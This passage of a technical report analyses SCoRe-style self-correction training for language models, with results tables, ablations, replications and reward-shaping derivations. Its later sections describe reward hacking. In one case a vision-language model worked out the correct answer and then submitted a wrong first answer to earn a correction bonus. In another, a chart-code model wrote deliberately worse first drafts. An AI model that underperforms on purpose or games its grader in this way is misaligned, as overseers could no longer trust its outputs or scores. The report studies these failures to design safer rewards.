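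Kumar and colleagues also tried a turn discount of 0.8, which passes 80% of the second attempt's reward back to the first. They combined it with an $\alpha$ of 1, and the model collapsed as it had in standard two-attempt training. This run differed from SCoRe in both settings, so it is unclear which one caused the collapse. The paper does not report a comparison of different values of $\alpha$ within SCoRe.

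In some experiments, the researchers gave the model extra first attempts to revise, collected by sampling the untrained model repeatedly. The model's own first attempts may have changed a good deal by Stage II, and the stored ones give it a wider range of mistakes to practise correcting. They found this especially useful when training problems were scarce.

The MATH run took 3,000 training steps. The training problems included 4,500 from the original MATH test set, which left 500 for testing. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini on only one round of revision because their infrastructure did not support more.

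### Results on MATH

The table compares the SCoRe model with the untrained one under the ordinary instruction to revise and under the Self-Refine prompts. The last two columns give the published percentages as numbers of problems.

| Method | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Gain (points) | Fixed, of 500 | Spoiled, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 23 | 79 |
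| Untrained, Self-Refine prompts | 52.8 | 51.8 | −1.0 | 16 | 21 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 29 | 7 |

Kumar and colleagues call this the first significantly positive gain from intrinsic self-correction. They report no statistical test, but the counts support the claim. If the model were equally likely to fix a wrong answer and spoil a right one, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 7 would occur about three times in 10,000.

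Their headline figure is a 15.6-point rise in the correction gain, from −11.2 to +4.4. Of the 78 problems this represents, 72 come from spoiling fewer right answers and only six from fixing more wrong ones. Copying every first answer would already have raised the gain to zero, so the 4.4 points measure useful revision better than the 15.6 do.

The small rise in the number of fixes understates the model's progress, because after training it had fewer mistakes to fix. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers (29 of 200), up from 9.7% before training, and spoiled 2.3% of its right ones (7 of 300), down from 30.0%. The fixing rate is now about 6.2 times the spoiling rate, well above the 1.5 times needed to break even when 60% of first answers are right.

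MATH problems have five difficulty levels. The SCoRe model never changed a right answer to a wrong one on the two easiest levels, and its revisions helped about equally on the other three.

Kumar and colleagues also read the revisions. Sometimes the model rewrote the whole solution, and sometimes it kept the correct parts and changed the rest. It was particularly good at repairing calculations, often by writing out more steps. In one example, it cancelled factors incorrectly and simplified 1/5 · 8/7 ÷ 12/20 to 4/21. On the second attempt, it cancelled them correctly and got 8/21.

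A revision can correct the answer without correcting the reasoning. Another example asks about a polynomial whose roots are distinct integers that must multiply to 33 or −33. The second attempt reaches the right final answer, 14, by comparing three sets of roots, but two of the sets have the wrong product, including one that multiplies to −99. The answer checker grades only the final answer, so a revision like this would earn the full 11 points in training.

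Revision also requires a second attempt, which the model could use in other ways. Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of using 32 solutions per problem. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all 32 solutions were independent. Sampling 16 solutions, revising each one once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. At least for this model, revising the first 16 worked better than sampling 16 more.

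### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of SCoRe mattered, Kumar and colleagues trained further versions on MATH, each with one part removed or replaced.

| Version | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Gain (points) | Gain, in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | +22 |
| No bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 | +13 |
| No Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 | +11 |
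| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 | +11 |
| No online first attempts | 60.4 | 60.6 | +0.2 | +1 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 | −12 |

The version without the bonus gives the most direct comparison of the two rewards. It went through the same Stage I and was then rewarded only for correctness on both attempts. Its first-attempt accuracy was the same as full SCoRe's, but its second-attempt accuracy was 1.8 points lower. The bonus seems to have improved revision without making first answers worse. Even without the bonus, Gemini still gained from revising after Stage I.

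Without Stage I, Stage II with the bonus still produced a gain of 2.2 points, even though it started from the untrained model with all its harmful revisions. Either Stage I or the bonus was enough to prevent complete collapse, and the two together did better than either alone. If their effects add up, removing both would leave a gain of about 0.4 points. This would fit the collapse in standard two-attempt training, but Kumar and colleagues published only training curves for that run, not its accuracy on the 500 test problems.

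Removing online first attempts, meaning new ones that the model writes throughout training, reduced the correction gain much more than removing the bonus did. The gain almost disappeared, even with the bonus in place. The discussion of these experiments does not describe this run, but presumably the model practised revising only stored attempts. Pair-SFT, which also relied on stored mistakes, had failed in a similar way. Stored attempts seem to be useful in addition to fresh ones but a poor substitute for them.

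Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in Stage II lowered accuracy on both attempts by about four to six points. Because STaR learns only from successes, it cannot directly penalize a revision that makes a correct answer wrong.

If final accuracy matters more than self-correction, the natural comparison is with the model trained on single attempts. Full SCoRe's second answers scored 2.6 points, or 13 problems, higher than that model's first answers, but took two attempts to produce. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore achieve most of the improvement over the untrained model's first answers, as long as the model isn't asked to revise.

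### How firm is the effect of the bonus?

SCoRe's 1.8-point lead over the version without the bonus is 9 problems out of 500. Whether that lead could be luck depends on how often the two models differed in correctness, which Kumar and colleagues do not report. If SCoRe solved 25 problems that the other version missed, and missed 16 that the other solved, a lead of at least 9 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in five. That much disagreement is plausible for two separately trained models, since the SCoRe model's own two attempts differed in correctness on 36 problems.

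This calculation accounts only for chance in which problems were in the test. Training is also random, because the model samples different attempts each time, so repeating it can produce a different model. Researchers usually measure this variation by training with several random seeds, but Kumar and colleagues report neither seeds nor error bars. When testing, they always took the model's most likely answer, which makes the test repeatable but doesn't show how much the results of a second training run would differ.

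The choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the model that is tested, may also have affected the results. For every reinforcement learning run, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest training reward. If that reward included the bonus, this selection favoured checkpoints with a large gap between the attempts, an advantage the version without the bonus didn't have.

The results also don't show what the bonus taught the model. For the reduced versions, Kumar and colleagues report only the accuracy at each attempt, not how many wrong answers the model fixed or how many right answers it spoiled. The nine extra problems could come from more corrections, fewer spoiled answers or both.

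The bonus may still be useful, since its effect goes in the expected direction and is large compared with the total gain of 4.4 points. But the evidence that two-attempt training as a whole helps is much stronger than the evidence that the bonus in particular does.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Kumar and colleagues could not release their trained Gemini models, so other groups have had to rebuild the method on open models, with mixed results.

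In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models with SCoRe on programming problems. The reward soon fell to zero for both models when training included a KL penalty, and the Llama model eventually collapsed even without one. If the zero refers to the total reward, the models had probably stopped solving problems at all, because a model that merely repeated its right answers would still earn 1 for each. The researchers suspect that a pass-or-fail reward gives a small model too little information about which attempts are worth exploring. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Kumar and colleagues improved the self-correction of a Gemma model with only 2 billion parameters.

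Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) of Microsoft Research had more success in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, where they rebuilt SCoRe as a baseline for their own method. They kept both stages, the multiplier of 10, the two KL penalties and the turn discount of 0. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with three seeds each, but for much less time than the original, at 250 steps for Qwen and 100 for Gemma.

In the main test, the model answers a question, writes the strongest case it can against its own answer, judges that case and then answers again, instead of simply being asked to revise. The table shows average accuracy over nine benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, science and general knowledge. "Revision training" rewards the final answer and penalizes the model for abandoning a correct answer, but gives no bonus for improvement.

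| Model | Training | First answer (%) | Answer after the challenge (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.3 | 50.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Single attempts | 54.1 | 50.1 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Revision training | 54.2 | 50.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | SCoRe | 55.3 | 53.2 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 27.0 | 19.9 | −7.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Single attempts | 37.0 | 23.1 | −13.9 |
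| Gemma-2 9B | Revision training | 36.9 | 28.5 | −8.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | SCoRe | 32.9 | 31.5 | −1.4 |

The SCoRe models lost the least accuracy of these versions and had the best final answers. This broadly supports the original finding that SCoRe improves second answers more than training on single attempts does. It is not a full replication, because the models still lost accuracy when they reconsidered their answers, and the test required them to argue with themselves, which SCoRe had not trained them to do.

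On Gemma, SCoRe's first answers were about four points worse than those of the other trained versions, which makes the change after the challenge look better. This may be because SCoRe trains the first attempt only in Stage II, which lasted just 50 steps. Formatting may also have contributed. During training, about 5% of SCoRe's first attempts on Gemma were unreadable because of their format, compared with under 2% for all other versions. An unreadable answer scores zero, so rewriting the same answer in the proper format would count as a correction.

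Abbasloo and Cheng also tested whether SCoRe had taught models when to change their answers. On 327 questions, they presented each model with arguments from 17 challengers, most of which were other language models. They split the change in final accuracy into the part due to first answers and the part due to decisions about whether to switch. With SCoRe, decisions about switching contributed −1.3 points on Qwen and +0.2 on Gemma, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Their own method gained 11.1 and 14.8 points from better decisions, but it had trained the models on exactly this kind of dispute. The result does not contradict SCoRe's low rate of changing correct answers to wrong ones on MATH, where the instruction to revise contains no argument for a particular wrong answer.

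Abbasloo and Cheng used three seeds, so their results also give a rough idea of how much SCoRe varies from run to run. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, the standard deviation of the SCoRe models' final accuracy was 0.7 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Gemma. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large, or 1.0 to 1.3 points. If Gemini's training varies about as much, a difference of 1.8 points suggests that the bonus has an effect, but it could still be chance. Finding out would take several runs with the bonus and several without it, all from the same Stage I model. Abbasloo and Cheng did not include a SCoRe run without the bonus, and their revision training differs from SCoRe in too many other ways to isolate the bonus's effect.

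## What does the bonus change in the mathematics?

Because the first attempt is already written when the model starts the second, SCoRe's bonus pushes second attempts in the same average direction as a plain correctness reward, but 11 times as hard. This is true even though the second attempt earns 11 for fixing a mistake and only 1 for leaving a right answer alone. If the first attempt also received the bonus, a model could earn most by getting its first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it.

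Both results are easier to follow with an older theorem about which extra rewards are safe to add.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a well-known failure. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with an extra reward for progress. The program learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. Such loops earn reward when approaching the goal is rewarded and moving away isn't penalized.

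Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$ the program can be in. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, a bicycle that circles back to its starting point loses on one half of the circle whatever it gained on the other.

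They proved that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some tasks.

The reason is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for an episode, meaning one run through a task, that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and then stops:

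$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving only the starting and final potentials. Of these, only the final potential can affect which policy is best, because the policy influences where the episode ends but not where it starts.

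Grześ gives an example with two endings. One gives a real reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no real reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the reward for entering the first is $100 + 10\gamma$ and the reward for entering the second is $1000\gamma$, so the second is larger whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes a zero potential at the end as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite.

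Shaping rewards that sum to zero can still speed up learning, because they change when rewards arrive. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for learners that estimate how much reward each action will bring, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as starting from different estimates without shaping. The potential acts as a first guess, which experience then corrects.

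### Correctness as a potential

The two-attempt procedure has three states: the problem alone, the problem with the first attempt, and the problem with both attempts. Let the potential be $\alpha$ times the correctness of the latest answer, so that it is 0, then $\alpha r_1$, then $\alpha r_2$. Without discounting, the two moves earn

$$F_1 = \alpha r_1, \qquad F_2 = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

The second payment is SCoRe's improvement bonus. Together the two payments come to $\alpha r_2$, which is just the final answer's outcome reward multiplied by $\alpha$. SCoRe leaves out the first payment, and this changes the total considerably. The table adds up the rewards for both attempts, with $\alpha = 10$:

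| First → second attempt | Correctness only | Payments at both attempts | Both payments, final potential zero | Payment at the second attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both attempts are rewarded, the total is $r_1 + 11r_2$. Two right answers still score highest, but the second answer counts 11 times as much as the first, so a model might accept a less accurate first attempt if that improved its second. If the original reward had covered only the second answer, the total would be $11r_2$. The optimal policies would then stay the same, since Ng and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change them.

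The theorem requires the final potential to be zero. The second bonus then becomes $-\alpha r_1$, which cancels the first, so the total reward is again $r_1 + r_2$. The theorem's guarantee now holds, but the second attempt no longer receives extra reward for improving on the first.

With the payment at the second attempt only, the total is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2 ,$$

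or $-9r_1 + 11r_2$. A right first answer now costs 9, because the payment that would have offset this charge is missing. The theorem offers no protection here. Paying the bonus just once, so that a model can't collect it repeatedly like the bicycle, isn't enough either. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, point out that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action scores best.

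The penalty can do harm only if training passes it back to the first attempt, which SCoRe does not do. The two results below are this report's own derivations from SCoRe's update rule, not claims made by Kumar and colleagues.

### With a turn discount of 0, the first answer is a baseline

SCoRe trains the first attempt on $r_1$ alone and the second on $R_2$, which can be rearranged as

$$R_2 = (1+\alpha)\,r_2 - \alpha r_1 .$$

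The input to the second attempt, $x_2$, contains the first attempt, so $r_1$ is fixed before the model writes a word of $y_2$. The model doesn't know whether $r_1$ is 0 or 1, but nothing it writes now can change it. That makes $\alpha r_1$ a baseline, so it drops out of the average update:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_2}\big[R_2\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x_2)\big] = (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y_2}\big[r_2\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x_2)\big].$$

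SCoRe's four rewards show the same result. A right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether the first answer was wrong (11 against 0) or right (1 against −10). Under the plain correctness reward, the difference is 1 in both cases. The bonus therefore multiplies the advantage of a right second answer by 11, both for fixing a wrong answer and for keeping a right one.

The bonus does not make revising more attractive relative to copying. Kumar and colleagues describe it as emphasizing attempts that change the answer's correctness, with a heavy penalty for spoiling a right answer, and this is true of the individual rewards. Under a correctness reward, copying earned the untrained Gemini model 0.112 more per problem than revising. With the bonus, copying earns an average of 0.526 and revising earns 0.414 − 10 × 0.112 = −0.706, so the gap grows to 1.232, exactly 11 times as large.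 Revising still breaks even at the same ratio of fixing to spoiling.

The average training reward can give the opposite impression. In the earlier example, one policy improves from 60 right answers in 100 to 90, while the other gets 90 both times. The first earns an average of 0.9 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.9 on its second attempts, and the other earns 0.9. But the first policy's advantage comes entirely from its worse first answers, and a turn discount of 0 gives those answers no credit for it.

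### Greater weight on the second attempt

The factor of 11 matters because the training objective also includes the first attempt's reward and the KL penalty. Dividing the whole objective by 11 gives an equivalent objective in which the second attempt's correctness has its usual weight, the first attempt's correctness has a weight of 0.09, and the KL penalty's weight falls from 0.01 to about 0.0009.

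Since the same parameters produce both attempts, the bonus makes training focus mostly on second attempts. The lower weight on first attempts doesn't seem to have hurt first-attempt accuracy on MATH, which was 60.0% with and without the bonus. Learning to revise better may have helped first answers too, as it did when Kumar and colleagues trained on second attempts alone.

The theorem about optimal policies assumes there is no KL penalty, so the penalty needs separate treatment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) covers policies that maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is closely related to a KL penalty. Potential-based shaping leaves these policies unchanged, but multiplying the reward changes them.

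For the second attempt, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y_2 \mid x_2) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x_2)\, e^{R_2/\beta}.$$

The part of $R_2$ that depends on $r_1$ is the same for every possible second attempt, so it cancels, but the factor of 11 remains. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 1, a correctness reward would raise this to about 40%, and the same reward multiplied by 11 would raise it to over 99.9%.

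SCoRe's $\beta$ is only 0.01, so even without the bonus, the reward favours right answers almost without limit. The bonus therefore has little effect on where training would eventually end up, but it makes the penalty weaker relative to the reward during training. For example, a penalty of 0.03 on a second attempt for drifting from the reference model is 3% of the difference between right and wrong under a correctness reward, and about 0.3% with the bonus.

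Removing the bonus from SCoRe also cuts the second attempt's weight from 11 to 1, so the 1.8-point difference between the two versions, if it is real, could come from the weight alone. A cleaner test would reward the first attempt with $r_1$ and the second with $11r_2$, with no subtraction. If that version matched full SCoRe, comparing the two attempts would be unnecessary. Kumar and colleagues do not report such a run.

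### Less noise

Two rewards with the same average update can still train differently, because each step uses a limited number of samples. Subtracting $10r_1$ may help here. Suppose the model's four outcomes on one problem are as frequent as they were for the trained SCoRe model across the MATH test. Its second answer is then usually right when its first was right and wrong when its first was wrong, so much of the variation in $r_2$ reflects the first attempt rather than the quality of the revision.

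If the algorithm subtracts the problem's average reward, as an ordinary baseline does, the second attempts are weighted as follows:

| First → second attempt | Frequency | Weight with reward $11r_2$ | Weight with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 58.6% | +3.92 | −0.08 |
| Wrong → right | 5.8% | +3.92 | +9.92 |
| Wrong → wrong | 34.2% | −7.08 | −1.08 |
| Right → wrong | 1.4% | −7.08 | −11.08 |

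The standard deviation of the weights is 5.3 without the subtraction and 2.8 with it. The best baseline that accounts for the first answer's correctness would also give about 2.8, so SCoRe's subtraction is close to ideal in this example. The noise in the updates also depends on the gradients, but nearly halving the spread of the weights should usually reduce that noise.

The weights suggest one way the bonus could slow behaviour collapse. With $11r_2$, every right answer the model keeps makes copying more likely. With the bonus, a kept right answer has almost no effect, and the model learns not to change right answers to wrong ones from the rare cases where it does so. The two rewards have the same effect over many samples, but over a few hundred, the bonus encourages copying far less steadily.

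The noise reduction depends on how the algorithm computes its baseline. Kumar and colleagues use a leave-one-out method, which compares each sample with the average of the other samples for the same input. If the samples are revisions of the same first attempt, they share $r_1$, which cancels in the comparison, so the bonus doesn't reduce the noise any further. If they are complete pairs of attempts at the same problem, their first answers can differ, and the bonus still reduces the noise.

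Noise could also help explain why, without Stage I, the model trained with the bonus gained 2.2 points from revising while the model trained only on second attempts collapsed. The average update doesn't explain this gap, because a weight of 0.09 on the first attempt is close to none and the two models' average updates were therefore similar. The relatively weaker KL penalty or luck might also account for the gap.

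### When the first attempt shares in the bonus

With a turn discount $g$ above 0, the first attempt's return, meaning all the reward credited to it, is

$$r_1 + g\,R_2 = (1 - g\alpha)\,r_1 + g(1+\alpha)\,r_2 .$$

If $g\alpha$ is greater than 1, the factor in front of $r_1$ is negative, so a model that can get the second answer right either way earns more reward by deliberately getting the first one wrong. Two right answers earn $1+g$, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $g(1+\alpha)$, which is $g\alpha - 1$ more.

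The table gives the first attempt's return for three settings. The middle one is the turn-discount run that Kumar and colleagues tried.

| First → second attempt | No bonus, $g=1$ | $\alpha=1$, $g=0.8$ | $\alpha=10$, $g=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1.6 | 11 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | 0.2 | −9 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With SCoRe's multiplier of 10 and a turn discount of 1 (no discounting), a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 11, while two correct answers earn 2. Any turn discount above 0.1 makes failing first the better choice. SCoRe avoids this only because it sets the turn discount to 0. Later researchers have observed models that learned to fail first under other settings.

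A real model can't be sure of getting the second answer right, and a bad first attempt might mislead it. Let $p$ be its chance of a right second answer after a right first one, and $q$ its chance after a deliberately wrong one. Failing first pays if

$$p - q < \frac{g\alpha - 1}{g(1+\alpha)} .$$

For $\alpha = 10$ and $g = 1$, the right-hand side is 9/11, so failing the first attempt is worthwhile unless it lowers second-attempt accuracy by more than about 82 percentage points.

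The trained SCoRe model was right on 97.7% of its second attempts after a right first answer and 14.5% after a wrong one. At those rates, a right first answer would return an average of 1.74 and a wrong one 1.60. Even genuine mistakes, most of which the model could not fix, would lower its average return by only 0.14. A deliberate mistake on a problem the model can solve should be much easier to fix, so it would clearly return more than a right first answer.

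Adding the missing term $\alpha r_1$ back to the first attempt's reward removes the incentive. The coefficient of $r_1$ becomes $1 + \alpha(1-g)$, which is positive for any turn discount up to 1. Keeping $\alpha$ small also works. Müller and Kudenko follow a similar rule in their robot-control experiments, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. They cap the potential at 0.9 so that the final step's reward stays positive after the potential is subtracted. In the two-attempt setting without discounting, the same cap would keep a right first answer worth slightly more than a wrong one.

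### Kumar and colleagues' run with a turn discount

In the run with $\alpha = 1$ and $g = 0.8$, the product $g\alpha$ is 0.8, just below the threshold. Two right answers return 1.8 and a wrong answer followed by a right one returns 1.6, so failing on purpose increases the expected return only if it raises second-attempt accuracy by more than 12.5 percentage points. The best policy is to answer correctly on the first attempt and keep that answer. The model stopped correcting its answers, which the inequality allows.

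This is weak support for the formula, because training on correctness alone had ended the same way. It is also somewhat unclear what the published curves show. Kumar and colleagues give $\alpha$ as 1 in the text, but the caption describes the experiment as standard multi-turn training, their name for training without the bonus.

A run with the same turn discount and $\alpha = 10$ would be a stronger test. Two right answers would still return 1.8, but a wrong answer followed by a right one would return 8.8. Under the formula, first-attempt accuracy should then fall while second-attempt accuracy does not, provided the strategy turns up during training. Kumar and colleagues do not report this combination.

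### Where practical training departs from the formulas

The derivations assume that the algorithm uses the rewards unchanged, except for subtracting a baseline. Many training programs rescale the rewards first. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the places where theoretical guarantees and practice often diverge.

GRPO, the algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, takes each sample's reward, subtracts the average for its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four revisions of the same first attempt, one right and three wrong. Under a correctness reward, the right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With the bonus, the rewards are 11, 0, 0, 0 if the first attempt was wrong, or 1, −10, −10, −10 if it was right. Both sets normalise to the same +1.73 and −0.58, so the bonus has no effect, not even on the second attempt's weight.

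If the group instead contains complete pairs of attempts, the bonus can reverse the sign of an update. Suppose that two pairs are right on both attempts, one goes from wrong to right, and one is wrong on both. A correctness reward for the second attempt gives each of the three right answers +0.58. Adding the bonus gives the corrected answer +1.72 and the two that were already right −0.50 each. If training only subtracted the group mean, such differences would average out over many groups. They may not when it also divides by the standard deviation, because the standard deviation depends on the attempts being scored.

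Clipping rewards, which means capping extreme values, can make the bonus favor keeping right answers over fixing wrong ones. If a program limited SCoRe's rewards to between −1 and 1, fixing a wrong answer would earn 1 and leaving it wrong would earn 0, while keeping a right answer would earn 1 and spoiling it would earn −1. Keeping a right answer would then matter twice as much as fixing a wrong one, so training would encourage more copying of the first answer. Some algorithms instead clip the size of the whole update, which would reduce the factor of 11 whenever the bonus made an update unusually large.

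Kumar and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. Adam would have almost completely cancelled an 11-fold increase in every gradient. But the bonus enlarges only the second attempt's reward, so the first attempt and the KL penalty still lose influence relative to it. With Adam, the second attempt's share of the update grows partly by reducing the first attempt's share, and the model does not simply learn 11 times faster.

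## When does a bonus for improvement backfire, and how is training kept stable?

A bonus for improvement backfires when training credits the first attempt with the reward the second one earns. This lets the model score higher by answering badly at first and then correcting itself. Two research groups reported this in 2026, one in a model that answers questions about images and the other in a model that writes code for charts. Calling the first failure "deliberate" describes a habit that training produces and doesn't imply that the model has a motive.

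The same experiments confirm that rewarding correctness alone tends to lead to behaviour collapse. The most successful remedies for both problems control which attempt a reward can change, and one of them works with the same reward that failed before.

### Correct working followed by a wrong answer

In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model that accepts images as well as text. They first used a short round of supervised fine-tuning to teach it to write both attempts in one response, with a marker between them. They then used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that gives each whole response a single weight, so a reward for the second attempt also makes the first attempt more likely.

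The first reward tried was 1 for a correct second attempt and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on the first and second attempts stayed almost identical throughout training. The next was a shaped reward, which gave 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong answers, and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The model began to exploit this reward after about 200 steps.

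In one of their examples, the model has to find the length of AB, given that AB and AC are in the ratio 2:5 and AC is 25. In its working, it calculates 10, checks the ratio and identifies B as the correct option, but it then submits D as its first answer. After the marker, it repeats the calculation and submits B, which earns a reward of 1 instead of 0.75.

Accuracy on the second attempt eventually fell as well. The researchers show this only in training curves and give no benchmark scores for the run. One plausible cause is that the same parameters produce both attempts, so a model that learns to submit a first answer that contradicts its working could start doing the same on the second.

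Ding and colleagues attribute their shaped reward to *SRPO*, a method for training vision-language models (not the training run of the same name mentioned earlier). However, the two rewards differ in an important way. The original pays 0.5 for a correct first answer, plus a further amount that depends on what the revision did. Ding's version in effect moves that 0.5 to the second answer. Leaving out the payments for format and length, the totals are:

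| First → second attempt | Original reward | Ding's version |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wrong → right | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Right → wrong | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |

Under the original method, two right answers earn the highest reward. Ding and colleagues also trained a model with this method. It averaged 68.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.1 for GRPO with the same number of samples. In that run, training showed no sign of breaking down, but the method showed no benefit over an ordinary correctness reward.

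### Worse first drafts of chart code

*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write Python code that reproduces a chart from a picture. After the first attempt, a program runs the code and shows the model either the resulting chart or an error message. Because the model receives this outside information, the task is not intrinsic self-correction, but the incentives are much the same.

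In these experiments, each attempt received a score $R$ between 0 and 1, mostly for matching the chart's type, layout, text and colours. The reward for the pair was

$$R_2 + w\,R_1 + \eta \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_2 > R_1],$$

where $w$ is the weight on the first attempt and the last term pays a fixed bonus $\eta$ for any improvement, however small. GRPO applied this total to both attempts. The table gives the results on ChartMimic, a test set of charts, with scores out of 100.

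| First-attempt weight | Bonus | First score | Second score | Charts improved (%) | Charts made worse (%) | Code repeated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 46.9 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 73.7 | 83.2 | 77.1 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 72.5 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 55.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 84.7 | 84.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.1 |

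With a bonus of 0.1, the first score was 15 points lower than without one. It was also lower than the 75.2 the model scored before reinforcement learning, so training had made the first drafts worse. Only 64.5% of the first programs ran, compared with 91.8% without the bonus. The second score hardly differed, so almost all of the apparent 17.6-point gain came from bad first drafts. The largest bonus lowered the second score too.

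Giving the first attempt a weight of 0.5 restored its quality, but the model went back to copying it. The model repeated its code on 55.6% of charts, and where both programs ran, the average score fell by 0.03 points.

### Why failing first paid

Ding's reward equals $r_2 - 0.25\,r_1$, so a correct first answer lowers the total. Apart from its scale, this is SCoRe's reward with a multiplier of 5/3 and no turn discounting, so it meets the condition for deliberately failing the first attempt. Failing first raises the expected reward unless it lowers accuracy on the second attempt by at least 25 percentage points. In the example about AB and AC, the model had already worked out the answer, so failing first probably did almost nothing to lower its accuracy on the second attempt.

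Normalising rewards within a group greatly amplifies the small difference between 1 and 0.75. Suppose the model gives eight responses to an easy problem. Seven are right on both attempts, and one slips on the first but is right on the second. After normalisation, the response with the slip gets a weight of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. The weights would be the same if the difference were 0.01, so shrinking the bonus would not help on such a problem.

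In Tang's runs with a weight of 0 on the first attempt, the model got no reward for that attempt itself, so a bonus of any size could make it worthwhile to fail the first attempt. With a bonus of 0.1, a bad first attempt increases the total reward whenever it lowers the second score by less than 10 points.

A weight of 0.5 on the first attempt doesn't completely remove the incentive to write a worse first draft, because the bonus is all-or-nothing. Writing a first draft 5 points worse than necessary lowers the reward by 0.025, but fixing it adds 0.1. The model improved only 2.2% of charts, so it evidently didn't learn to do this. Making the first draft much worse now lowered the reward by more than the bonus added, and the model may never have sampled enough small, repairable flaws to learn that they increased the total. A bonus proportional to the improvement would remove the incentive as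 long as its multiplier was no larger than the first attempt's weight.

The reward that Abbasloo and Cheng used to train models on arguments against their own answers passes the same test, even though it rewards both the first and final answers. A correct first answer earns 1 point. A correct final answer earns another 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong. Recovering from a wrong answer therefore earns at most 2 points, the same as being right twice. These totals exclude a smaller reward for judging the opposing answer correctly.

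They also subtract 0.5 for abandoning a right answer and 0.5 for rejecting a correct challenge to a wrong answer. Without the second penalty, the first would favour a model that never changes its answers.

### Keeping later rewards away from the first attempt

Ding and colleagues kept their shaped reward but, in the first stage of training, used it to update only the second attempt. A KL penalty held the first attempt close to the reference model, much as in SCoRe's Stage I. The accuracy gap between the attempts then widened gradually, without the earlier exploitation. This is good evidence that the exploitation came from letting the shaped reward update the first attempt, though these runs also used recombined answers, described below.

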